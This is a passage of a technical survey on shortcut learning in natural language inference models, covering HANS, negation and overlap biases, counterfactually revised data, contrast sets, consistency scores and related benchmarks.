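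Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a little more training would fix these failures. They trained MNLI models further on a few stress-test items, then measured accuracy on both the stress test and ordinary items. With 100 extra items, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on the negation and word-overlap tests, and it stayed accurate on ordinary items. This suggests that the model could learn to handle such phrases but had no examples of them in its original training data. The same method did little to improve accuracy on the spelling and length tests.

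Training ESIM on 100 items from the numbers test closed the whole gap between its ordinary and stress-test accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy fell. ESIM probably did not learn arithmetic from so few items. Three simple rules can score over 80% on this test because the way it was built leaves cues to the answers. For instance, the program that generates the test makes neutral pairs by swapping the premise and hypothesis of entailed pairs, which moves a phrase like "less than" from the hypothesis to the premise.

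Recovery on the negation test may be just as narrow. Naik and colleagues retrained the simple BiLSTM with an extra copy of every training item, adding "and false is not true" to each copy. The model's accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When they changed the phrase to "and green is not red", the model scored 49.0%.

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tested whether models use negation as a cue in ordinary text. They collected unaltered MNLI items whose hypotheses contain "not", "no", "any", "never" or "anything", half of them contradictions. Their BiLSTM scored 70.5% overall but only 45.7% on the non-contradictions, which implies about 95% on the contradictions. Some of that gap may arise because non-contradictions are harder, as the model must also tell entailment from neutral. The gap is still better evidence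 of the negation shortcut than a drop on the stress test, because the sentences are natural.

Zhou and Bansal then added stress-test items to the training data:

| Added training items | Non-contradictions, stress test | Non-contradictions, natural items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| 500 | 65.8% | 45.7% |
| 50,000 | 68.4% | 47.1% |

With 500 added items, the model learned to ignore the phrases but did no better on natural sentences. A model's score on the negation test, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether it uses the shortcut.

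### HANS: hypotheses made of the premise's own words

The word-overlap test lowers the overlap between the premise and hypothesis, and mainly catches models that then miss an entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for the opposite mistake, assuming an entailment because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), consists of new sentences generated from templates such as "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", and every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

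HANS targets three rules of thumb that a model might follow. The premise might seem to entail any hypothesis made from its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of its words (subsequence), or any complete phrase or clause within it (constituent). Each rule has five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it fails, with 1,000 items per template. The labels are entailment and non-entailment, so chance is 50%. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored as follows:

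| Rule | Example where the rule fails | Entailed items | Non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI. Difficulty alone cannot explain its errors on HANS, because nearly all of them involve labeling non-entailed items as entailed. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% on HANS, but their accuracy was similar on entailed (75%) and non-entailed items (77%).

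The training data contain few examples that would steer a model away from these rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI training items that support the lexical-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning that such a negation means contradiction, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

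When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS. To check whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they left some templates out of training. BERT did well on some of these, but got 0% on entailed passives after seeing only non-entailed passives in training.

### The opposite bias at low overlap

HANS contains only hypotheses whose words all occur in the premise. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) examined the full range of overlap. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then grouped SNLI items by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Non-entailment here includes both neutral and contradiction. The table omits the group with overlap from 60% to under 80%.

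| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

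The models strongly prefer entailment only when overlap is complete. As overlap falls, they miss more and more entailments, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. Some of these misses are probably due to difficulty, because recognizing entailment with few shared words requires more knowledge of word meanings. In one of their examples, a model has to connect "playing poker" at "a table" with a "card game" around "a flat surface". The complete-overlap row also needs some caution, because non-entailed items with complete overlap are rare in SNLI and their labels are less reliable.

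The reverse bias can partly explain the results of the tautology tests. In the loading-dock hypothesis, 4 of 10 words occur in the premise. Adding "and false is not true" changes that to 4 of 15, which moves the item from the 40% overlap group to the 20% group, where BERT's accuracy on entailed items is about 10 points lower. But this can't be the whole explanation, because XLNet's accuracy recovered when a tautology was repeated, even though repetition lowers overlap further.

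Methods that reduce one overlap bias may not reduce the other. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT together with a weak model that had already learned the superficial cues, so that BERT would be less likely to learn them. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS items rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but it missed about as many entailments as before when word overlap was low.

They also argue that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning. Before any NLI training, BERT scored 57.5% on entailed HANS items and 53.1% on non-entailed ones. After 32 training examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. The scores before training are weaker evidence, because BERT got only 42% on MNLI at that point and so could barely do the task. The speed of the change is more convincing, but the study included no larger models, so it cannot show whether scale slows the change.

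### Why passing HANS says little about negation

The templates that McCoy and colleagues list for HANS do not contain "not", "no" or "never", so they don't test whether a model treats these words as signs of contradiction. If they did, the scoring would still hide some of these errors, because HANS merges neutral with contradiction and a model that wrongly answers "contradiction" on a neutral item gets credit.

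*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted models on HANS items and on MNLI hypotheses with added negation phrases. With no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 100% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap items right and 96.7% of the entailed ones. Adding the negation phrases lowered its MNLI accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%.

GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often when the phrases were present, so the negation words do seem to matter here. However, the test is flawed because two of its six phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are not tautologies, and a literal reader could call an entailed hypothesis neutral once it includes them. With balanced labels, this affects about 11% of items, so it could explain at most about 11 of the 31 points GPT-4 lost.

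Yuan and colleagues also tested three sizes of one model family, LLaMA2-Chat, so their results are useful for studying scale. The prompts used for the table contain three worked examples, with either the answers alone or reasoning before each answer.

| Prompt | Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | MNLI | 40.2% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Answers only | MNLI with negation phrases | 37.0% | 50.3% | 45.2% |
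| Answers only | HANS lexical overlap, non-entailed | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| With reasoning | MNLI | 43.8% | 60.6% | 70.9% |
| With reasoning | MNLI with negation phrases | 39.3% | 47.5% | 58.5% |
| With reasoning | HANS lexical overlap, non-entailed | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |

With the answers-only prompt, the largest model called almost every HANS item an entailment, but it was more accurate than the smallest model on the negation test. With reasoning, the largest model was the best on both tests. With both prompts, accuracy on the negation test rose from the 7B model to the 70B model, but ordinary MNLI accuracy rose more, so the gap between them grew from 3 to 13 points without reasoning and from 5 to 12 with it.

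Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly, with or without worked examples. Their LLaMA2 scores support this for prompts with examples. But without examples, the 70B model beat the 7B model on the non-entailed items for all three HANS rules, while the 13B model did much worse than the 7B model on two of them.

### Changing the words and keeping the cues

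The tests so far either add strange text or change how much the two sentences overlap. *MERGE*, a test from October 2025, avoids both by taking a noun, verb or adjective that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis and replacing it with the same new word in each. In the running example, changing "sticks" to "baskets" would give a premise about a woman selling bamboo baskets and the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her baskets." The label, sentence structure, length, overlap and the word "not" all stay the same.

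The replacement words come from language models that predict missing words. Each replacement must be more probable than the original word in both sentences and belong to the same word class. The test starts from 2,222 SNLI items and draws up to 20 variants per item for each word class. In a manual check of 100 variants, 91 were good.

The table shows models fine-tuned only on SNLI. In the last column, an original item counts as correct only if the model gets at least 90% of its variants right. The figures in that column are calculated from the reported drops.

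| Model | Original items | Individual variants | At least 90% of variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 89.6% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| BERT-large | 87.2% | 87.4% | 82.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 90.1% | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 92.1% | 90.7% | 87.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.9% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 90.9% | 89.5% | 83.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.5% | 89.1% | 81.9% |

No model loses more than 1.4 points on individual variants. The larger drops come from the stricter score, which falls whenever a model's errors are spread over many items, and some of those errors will be on the flawed variants. When a model got the original item right, it met the 90% standard about 93% of the time. These results suggest that models are modestly sensitive to particular words, much less than the tautology tests imply.

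These results don't show that the models reason well, because the variants keep every cue that helped on the original item. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears would give the same answer to all 20 variants. When the replacements were words with scrambled letters, the models met the strictest thresholds more often than with real words, which suggests that the models can often answer from the rest of the pair.

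Size makes little difference here. DeBERTa's base and large versions score almost the same on every measure. BERT-large does worse than BERT-base, but it also scores 3.4 points lower on the ordinary SNLI test, so this copy may have been poorly fine-tuned. OPT-1.3B, the largest model in the table, drops the most under the strict score, but it also differs from BERT and DeBERTa in architecture and pretraining. GPT-2-large, which like OPT processes text only from left to right, has the second-largest drop.

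## Counterfactually revised examples

*MERGE* changes an item's words but keeps its label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead asked people to make a different label correct while changing as little text as possible. A model that relies on a cue the edit leaves in place will tend to keep its old answer, which is now wrong.

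The researchers started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. Crowd workers saw a pair, its label and a target label, and edited the hypothesis in one task and the premise in another. The researchers asked them to write coherent sentences, make the target label correct and avoid unnecessary changes. Each original pair led to four revised pairs, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled any disagreements among them. After the researchers dropped about 9% of the data, the test set had 800 pairs with revised premises and 800 with revised hypotheses, all made from the same 400 originals.

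Edits to the running example could look like this:

| Edited sentence | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction |
| Premise | A woman giving away bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. | Unchanged | Entailment |
| Premise | A woman carrying bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. | Unchanged | Neutral |
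| Hypothesis | Unchanged | A woman is taking money for her sticks. | Entailment |
| Hypothesis | Unchanged | A woman is taking money for her last sticks. | Neutral |

When only the premise changes, "not" appears once with each label, so it doesn't help a model predict the correct one. When the hypothesis changes, "not" disappears along with the contradiction, and the neutral version gains a modifier, which is typical of neutral hypotheses in SNLI. Editing the hypothesis can therefore let a model keep using shortcuts.

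### Why a hypothesis-only classifier scores one third

Suppose a hypothesis appears with its original premise and with both revised premises, so that each of the three labels is correct once. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis predicts the same label all three times, so it is right once. Its accuracy over all such triples is exactly one third, however many cues it has learned.

On the revised premises alone, it does worse the better it knows the cues. Let *a* be its accuracy on the original pairs. For the hypotheses that it originally got right, its answer is wrong on both revised pairs. For the others, its answer is right on one of the two. So its accuracy on the revised premises is

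(1 − a) / 2

Nothing similar holds for revised hypotheses, because the classifier gets a new sentence each time, and that sentence can contain new cues. Kaushik and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only BiLSTM and BERT-base, training both on ordinary SNLI pairs:

| Model | Training pairs | Original items | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only BiLSTM | 8,300 | 60.2% | 20.5% | 46.6% |
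| Hypothesis-only BiLSTM | 500,000 | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |
| BERT-base | 1,670 | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| BERT-base | 8,300 | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| BERT-base | 500,000 | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The formula predicts scores of 19.9% and 15.5% for the two hypothesis-only classifiers on the revised premises, close to their actual scores. The stronger classifier scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses, so workers often gave the new hypotheses the usual cues for their new labels. For example, "no" was among the words they most often inserted when turning an entailment or a neutral pair into a contradiction. The stronger classifier's score over both halves together was 34.3%, which is close to chance only because it averages a score far below chance with one far above it.

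BERT clearly uses the premise. With the most training data, its accuracy across the original pairs and the revised premises is about 66%, twice the maximum for a hypothesis-only classifier. But it loses 36 points on revised premises and only 16 on revised hypotheses, as one would expect if cues hurt it when the premise is revised and help it when the hypothesis is revised.

Some of that difference may arise because the revised examples are harder or have doubtful labels. For example, one worker changed "A woman is cutting something with scissors" to "A woman is reading something about scissors" so that it would contradict "A woman uses a tool", but a careful reader might call the new pair neutral.

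More training data raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises from 39.7% to 54.3%, but the gap between its accuracy on original items and on revised premises grew from 32.5 points to 36.1. All these scores come from one size of BERT, so they show an effect of training data, not of scale.

The revised premises are also unsuitable as a training set on their own, because they reverse the cues in the same way as a hard subset. A hypothesis written as a contradiction now appears only with the labels entailment and neutral. BERT trained on 3,300 revised-premise pairs scored 66.3% on other revised premises but 50.6% on original items, where BERT trained on 1,670 ordinary pairs scored about 22 points higher.

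### When edits weaken a cue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out when small edits remove the link between a word and a label. They assume two labels instead of three, and an ideal dataset in which each word occurs equally often with both. They model annotator bias as people rejecting a fraction *r* of the items that pair the word with the "wrong" label. The share of the word's occurrences that carry the favoured label then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *r*), which is 80% when *r* is 0.75.

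Editors then pick items at random, change them and relabel them. The result depends on two quantities, both measured on the edited items that contain the word:

- *s* is the share of these items whose label changed.
- *e* is the share of these items in which the editor added the word.

If bias means the favoured label's share minus one half, their result simplifies to

new bias = old bias × (1 − e) × (1 − 2s)

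The new bias is zero if there was no original bias, if editors added every occurrence of the word (e = 1), or if half the edits changed the label (s = 1/2). The second condition isn't practical for real text, so Gardner and colleagues recommend changing the label in about half the edits.

For a word that editors never add, the 80% share develops as follows:

| Edits that change the label | Favoured label's share in the edited items | Share in originals and edited items together |
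|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A quarter | 65% | 72.5% |
| Half | 50% | 65% |
| All | 20% | 50% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of originals and edited items. The bottom row is the two-label version of revising premises. In that row, the edited items reverse the cue, and adding the originals back cancels it. The recommendation to change half the labels therefore works when the edited items are used alone. If the originals are kept, every edit has to change the label.

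The result also assumes that whether an edit adds a given word is independent of whether it changes the label. Gardner and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for edits made by people and offer the result as a guideline. Edits to the premise come close to satisfying it for words in the hypothesis, since those words never change. Edits to the hypothesis violate it badly, because workers add "not" in order to create a contradiction.

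A word can still matter after its correlation with the label is removed. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether editing the word would change the label. Across the three bamboo-stick premises, "not" does not predict the label, yet deleting it from the hypothesis would turn the original contradiction into an entailment. A model should stop treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, but it still has to take the word into account. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) gives a related warning that balancing a dataset too much discards meaningful signal.

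### Using the premise and the cue together

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises to change the correct label, and RoBERTa-base gave the new label 73% of the time on average. One of them wrote each new premise, and the other labelled the pair without seeing the old label or the intended one. A model that counts words and short phrases in both sentences gave the new label 16% of the time, so the new premises contained few simple cues to the label.

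A model can respond correctly to a changed premise and still use a shortcut. Suppose a model adds up evidence for each label, and "not" always contributes 2 points to contradiction. A premise saying that the woman is giving her sticks away for free might contribute 5 points to entailment, so the model answers correctly. A premise saying only that she is handing out sticks might contribute 1 point, so the model answers "contradiction". The model uses both the premise and the cue each time, but the cue decides the answer only when the premise is less clear, so a test made of very clear edits would miss the shortcut.

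Models do seem to associate individual words with labels in this way. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT-base, a pretrained model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label in the training data than for the 50 words least tied to it. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so the effect in full sentences could be larger or smaller.

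RoBERTa may have done better here than BERT did on the crowd workers' premises partly because these edits are clearer. In one edit by Srikanth and Rudinger, a girl walking an ox in a green field becomes a girl on an ox "in the middle of the Sahara", which supports the hypothesis that she is riding in a desert. A less clear edit came from a crowd worker who, told to change as little as possible, gave a man on a riverbank "only a camera" to contradict "He is fishing." RoBERTa is also the stronger model, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the edits.

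RoBERTa's weakest result, 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment, could also reflect reliance on a cue. In the running example, a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks "to feed her children" would support the hypothesis that she is selling them "to help provide for her family". A model that links clauses of purpose with neutral might still label this pair neutral. Many of RoBERTa's actual errors on these items were "neutral" labels, but a model with too strict a standard for entailment would make the same errors.

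### Training on revised items

Testing a model on revised items helps to show what it learned from ordinary data, but it is harder to establish whether training on them teaches it something else. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced most of an 8,300-pair training set with revised pairs, BERT's accuracy on revised premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on original items fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. But the training and test edits came from the same procedure, so BERT may have learned the editors' habits.

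Elazar and colleagues got an even larger improvement by adding MNLI training pairs with randomly swapped premises, labelled neutral. T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Here too the model may have learned something narrow, such as checking for shared words.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, therefore tested on data from elsewhere. They trained RoBERTa-base on three sets:

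- the 8,300 original and revised pairs from the 2019 study;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, sampled five times;
- the 1,700 original pairs from the 2019 study, without their revisions.

They trained on each set 20 times with different settings and compared median scores. On MNLI, the revised set did better than the 1,700 originals but no better than the ordinary set of equal size. On the negation stress test, it did worse than both, so adding revised pairs to the originals made the model less robust.

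Part of the reason may be that revised items repeat most of the original text. The ordinary set contained about 60,200 distinct four-word sequences, the revised set 42,500 and the originals 21,500. Huang and colleagues argue that if revising an item takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to collect revisions for training. They still recommend revised items for testing.

### Too few kinds of edit

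Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to the limited variety of the edits. In their example, the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza. An editor turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because only the verb differs between the two versions, a model trained on them can learn to rely on the verb alone. It may then miss the contradiction when "two" is changed to "three".

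Joshi and He formalise this with a linear model and two labels. Every feature that the edits leave alone occurs equally with both labels once originals and revisions are combined, so the model gives it no weight. This removes shortcuts, as intended, but also any legitimate evidence that the editors did not change. They prove that if the edited features carry too little of the legitimate evidence, training on the revisions gives a larger error than training without them.

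They then sorted the actual SNLI edits into six types and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 items, each half originals and half revisions of a single type. The baseline was trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI items.

| Training items | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
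| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with replaced or inserted words improved performance on the same type of edit but reduced it on the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases worked better across types, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others. Mixing more types into a training set of fixed size raised accuracy on MNLI, which supports this explanation. Revised data beat ordinary data on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 items. The advantage may also depend on the model. In one comparison, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on revised data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with revised data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

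The revisions also strengthened the negation cue. Contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word in the revised data than in the original data. When models were trained on revised rather than ordinary data, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on unaltered MNLI items that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and from 57.5% to 49.6% on the negation stress test.

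The 8,300-pair set used by Huang and colleagues mixes revised premises with revised hypotheses. The revised hypotheses are the likely cause of its poor results, since revising a premise changes the label but leaves the negation words in the hypothesis where they were. The results therefore don't show that revised premises would fail by themselves.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) edited only the premises. A language model rewrote the premises of SNLI items whose hypotheses contain strong cues such as "nobody is", and two language models checked the results. Román Jaimes then trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, on the originals and revisions, adding a fresh sample of ordinary items in each pass through the data. The share of original–revised pairs in which the model got both items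 right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

The same procedure produced the test pairs, so it is unclear whether the gain carries over to other data. The balancing is also incomplete because each hypothesis gets only one new label. Contradictions become entailments but never neutral pairs, so a model could still learn that a hypothesis containing "nobody is" is not neutral.

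## Contrast sets and the consistency score

Román Jaimes gave a model credit only when it labelled both an original item and its revision correctly. This scoring method comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They proposed that dataset builders take some of their test items and write a few close variants of each, usually with a different label. An item and its variants form a contrast set, and consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every item correctly.

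The "decision boundary" in the title separates items with one correct label from items with another. An ordinary test set checks it poorly because its items have the same gaps as the training data. In SNLI, for example, hypotheses that contain "sleeping" are almost never entailed, in the training set or the test set, so a model that always answers "contradiction" for them will rarely be wrong. A small edit that makes such a hypothesis true creates an item just across the boundary, where that answer is wrong.

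For a test item x, a contrast set is a sample from

{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

where x′ is a variant, y′ is its correct label, d measures how different the two items are and ε is a small limit. Gardner and colleagues give no formula for d and let experts judge what counts as a small change. They advise against using crowd workers, who may not know what the dataset should test. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the variants would then target that model's peculiarities. For most datasets, a variant took one to three minutes to write.

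Their ten datasets cover film reviews, reading comprehension, grammatical parsing and captions for pairs of images, among other tasks. None is SNLI or MNLI, so contrast sets for NLI come from other work, which often uses looser rules.

### How accuracy turns into consistency

Suppose a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent of one another. In groups of four, its consistency is

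0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

This model uses no shortcut. It makes occasional random mistakes, and a third of the groups happen to contain at least one.

Suppose another model gets both items right in 60% of a test's pairs and exactly one item right in the rest. Its accuracy is 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%, and its consistency is 60%. A shortcut could explain the pairs with only one correct answer. If the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes, a model that follows a cue in the hypothesis gives the same answer to both items, so it can get only one right.

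Unfortunately, random errors produce almost the same score. A model with 80% accuracy and independent errors has a consistency of 0.8², or 64%, on pairs. More generally, if a model has accuracy *a* on groups of *k* items, then

1 − k(1 − a) ≤ consistency ≤ a

If each group has k examples and the model's accuracy is a, consistency is at least 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that is negative, and at most a. It is lowest when the errors are spread over as many groups as possible, and highest when they fall together in the same groups. For groups of four at 90% accuracy, it can be anything from 60% to 90%.

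This supports the objection that consistency is stricter by construction, so a low score doesn't show that a model uses shortcuts. The table gives four of the ten datasets as examples. Its last column is a rough estimate based on the two accuracies and the average number of variants per set.

| Dataset | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, variants | Variants per set | Consistency | If errors were independent |
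|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 1 | 77.8% | 79% |
| Stance towards a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 1 | 78.8% | 77% |
| Captions for image pairs (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 2.1 | 30.1% | 27% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 4.8 | 59.0% | 17% |

On the first three datasets, consistency is close to what independent errors would produce, so it adds little to the two accuracies. Most of the fall from 76% to 30% on NLVR2 occurs because consistency counts a set only if every answer in it is correct. On BoolQ, consistency is far higher than independent errors would produce, so the errors cluster in certain sets.

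The drop in accuracy from originals to variants is better evidence of a problem than a low consistency score. When the researchers took four of the tests themselves, their accuracy on film reviews fell by only 0.4 points, while BERT's fell by 9.6. They don't report human consistency, but their accuracy of about 94% on film reviews would give a consistency of about 89% if their errors were independent.

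Comparing consistency with accuracy can still suggest that a model follows cues. On the contrast set that Román Jaimes built from SNLI, ELECTRA-Small had an accuracy of 81.6% and a consistency of 63.5%. At that accuracy, consistency would be about 67% if errors within a pair were independent, and it could not be lower than 63.2%. So the model got both items wrong in only about 0.3% of pairs, instead of the 3% expected from independent errors. When it got one item wrong, it almost always got the other right, as a model that follows cues would. A hypothesis-only model had an accuracy of 49.3% on the same items and a consistency of exactly zero.

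Low consistency is some evidence of cue use, but not conclusive evidence. With three labels, a model can respond to an edit and still choose the wrong label, for instance by moving from "contradiction" to "neutral" when the answer is "entailment". This lowers the score as much as not responding at all. High consistency is also inconclusive, because nobody can write every variant of an item. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model has a fault but not that it has none.

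Consistency can also exaggerate the effect of size. With independent errors and groups of four, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% raises consistency from 41% to 66%. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports a similar jump on CondaQA, a reading-comprehension test that groups each passage with three edited versions. Llama 3.2's accuracy was 48.6% with 1 billion parameters and 58.9% with 3 billion, while its consistency rose from 2.1% to 14.8%. With independent errors, those accuracies would give consistencies of about 6% and 12%. The smaller model may fall below 6% because it often gave the same answer to every version. But accuracy alone could account for most of the larger model's 14.8%.

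### Rewriting SNLI and MNLI by rule

*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for automatically generating variants of SNLI and MNLI items. A hand-built grammar of English turns a sentence into a representation of its meaning. A rule changes one feature of that representation, such as the tense, and the grammar turns the result back into sentences. The language model GPT-2 then selects the most natural one. The method works on about a fifth of the pairs.

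Two of the tested rules change entailments and contradictions to neutral. One adds "may" to the premise, and the other puts either the premise or the hypothesis in the past and the remaining sentence in the future. Two more rules keep the label. One makes both sentences passive, and the other rephrases them in the form "It is Alice who is driving a car."

The program assigns the new labels by rule. Three experts checked 100 of the new pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels that the rules kept, but only 76% of those they changed. For example, the tense rule labels the pair "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating" neutral, although the first sentence still contradicts the second.

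RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI, gave these results:

| Change | Correct label | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Unchanged | 95.3% | 91.0% |
| "It is ... who" | Unchanged | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| "May" in the premise | Neutral | 90.9% | 15.1% |
| Past and future, one order | Neutral | 93.2% | 5.4% |
| Past and future, other order | Neutral | 91.6% | 42.0% |

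Wrong labels cannot explain scores of 5% and 15%, even if a quarter of the labels are wrong. But a model that compares the two sentences carefully and ignores only tense would fail in the same way, so these failures don't show that RoBERTa relies on annotators' cues. RoBERTa also had few examples to learn tense from in its training data. Among the MNLI sentences that the program could parse, only 0.6% contain this use of "may", and pairs with clashing tenses are missing.

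When Li and colleagues added rewritten pairs to the training data, accuracy on all three label-changing rules rose to 99% or more. But these rules always produce the label neutral, so "may" in the premise becomes a new cue. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have memorised this cue.

They also use "consistency" differently, to mean that a model gives the same answer before and after a change, whether or not that answer is right. This makes sense for passives, but for "may" it would reward a model for ignoring the edit. Their figures for the label-changing rules instead fit the stricter definition, which requires both answers to be right.

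Model size made little difference. On the rewritten SNLI pairs, BERT-base scored 47.0% and BERT-large 47.7%, while RoBERTa-base scored 47.7% and RoBERTa-large 46.3%. On the rewritten MNLI pairs, both large models scored about 2 points higher than the base models, but they had a similar advantage on ordinary MNLI, so the gap between the two tests stayed the same.

### Which words a negation applies to

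*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,202 contrast sets to test whether models correctly handle the scope of a negation, the part of the sentence it applies to. The sets start from SNLI sentences with one noun replaced by a more general or more specific one. Falling off a horse doesn't entail falling off a racehorse, so that pair is neutral, but *not* falling off a horse does entail not falling off a racehorse. A negation reverses the inference this way only if it applies to the falling.

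Each set has six items, with zero, one or two negations that appear in both premise and hypothesis. The label, entailment or neutral, follows from the two nouns and the number of negations in scope rather than from annotators' votes. The table shows accuracy for RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-base, both fine-tuned on MNLI and two other datasets, and for OpenAI's InstructGPT with its best prompt, which includes worked examples and reasoning.

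| Negations | Example premise | Ignoring negation | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse | 100% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 99% |
| One, out of scope | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 100% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 97% |
| Two, out of scope | The cowboy, not very old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | 100% | 97.0% | 81.5% | 98% |
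| Two, in scope | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 100% | 96.5% | 91.0% | 89% |
| One, in scope | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 69% |
| One in, one out | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 43% |

A program that ignores every negation gets four of the six items right, so its accuracy is 67% and its consistency is zero. InstructGPT's overall accuracy is higher, at 82%, but its consistency cannot exceed 43%, its score on the last kind of item. RoBERTa's consistency cannot exceed 3%. Here the scores on individual conditions are more useful than consistency would be, because they show which mistake the models make.

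When RoBERTa makes that mistake, it answers as if the negations weren't there. This differs from the negation shortcut, which takes "not" as a sign of contradiction. A model using that shortcut would miss the entailments among the items with a negation out of scope, where RoBERTa scores 97%. RoBERTa may have learned from its training data that a word shared by both sentences makes no difference.

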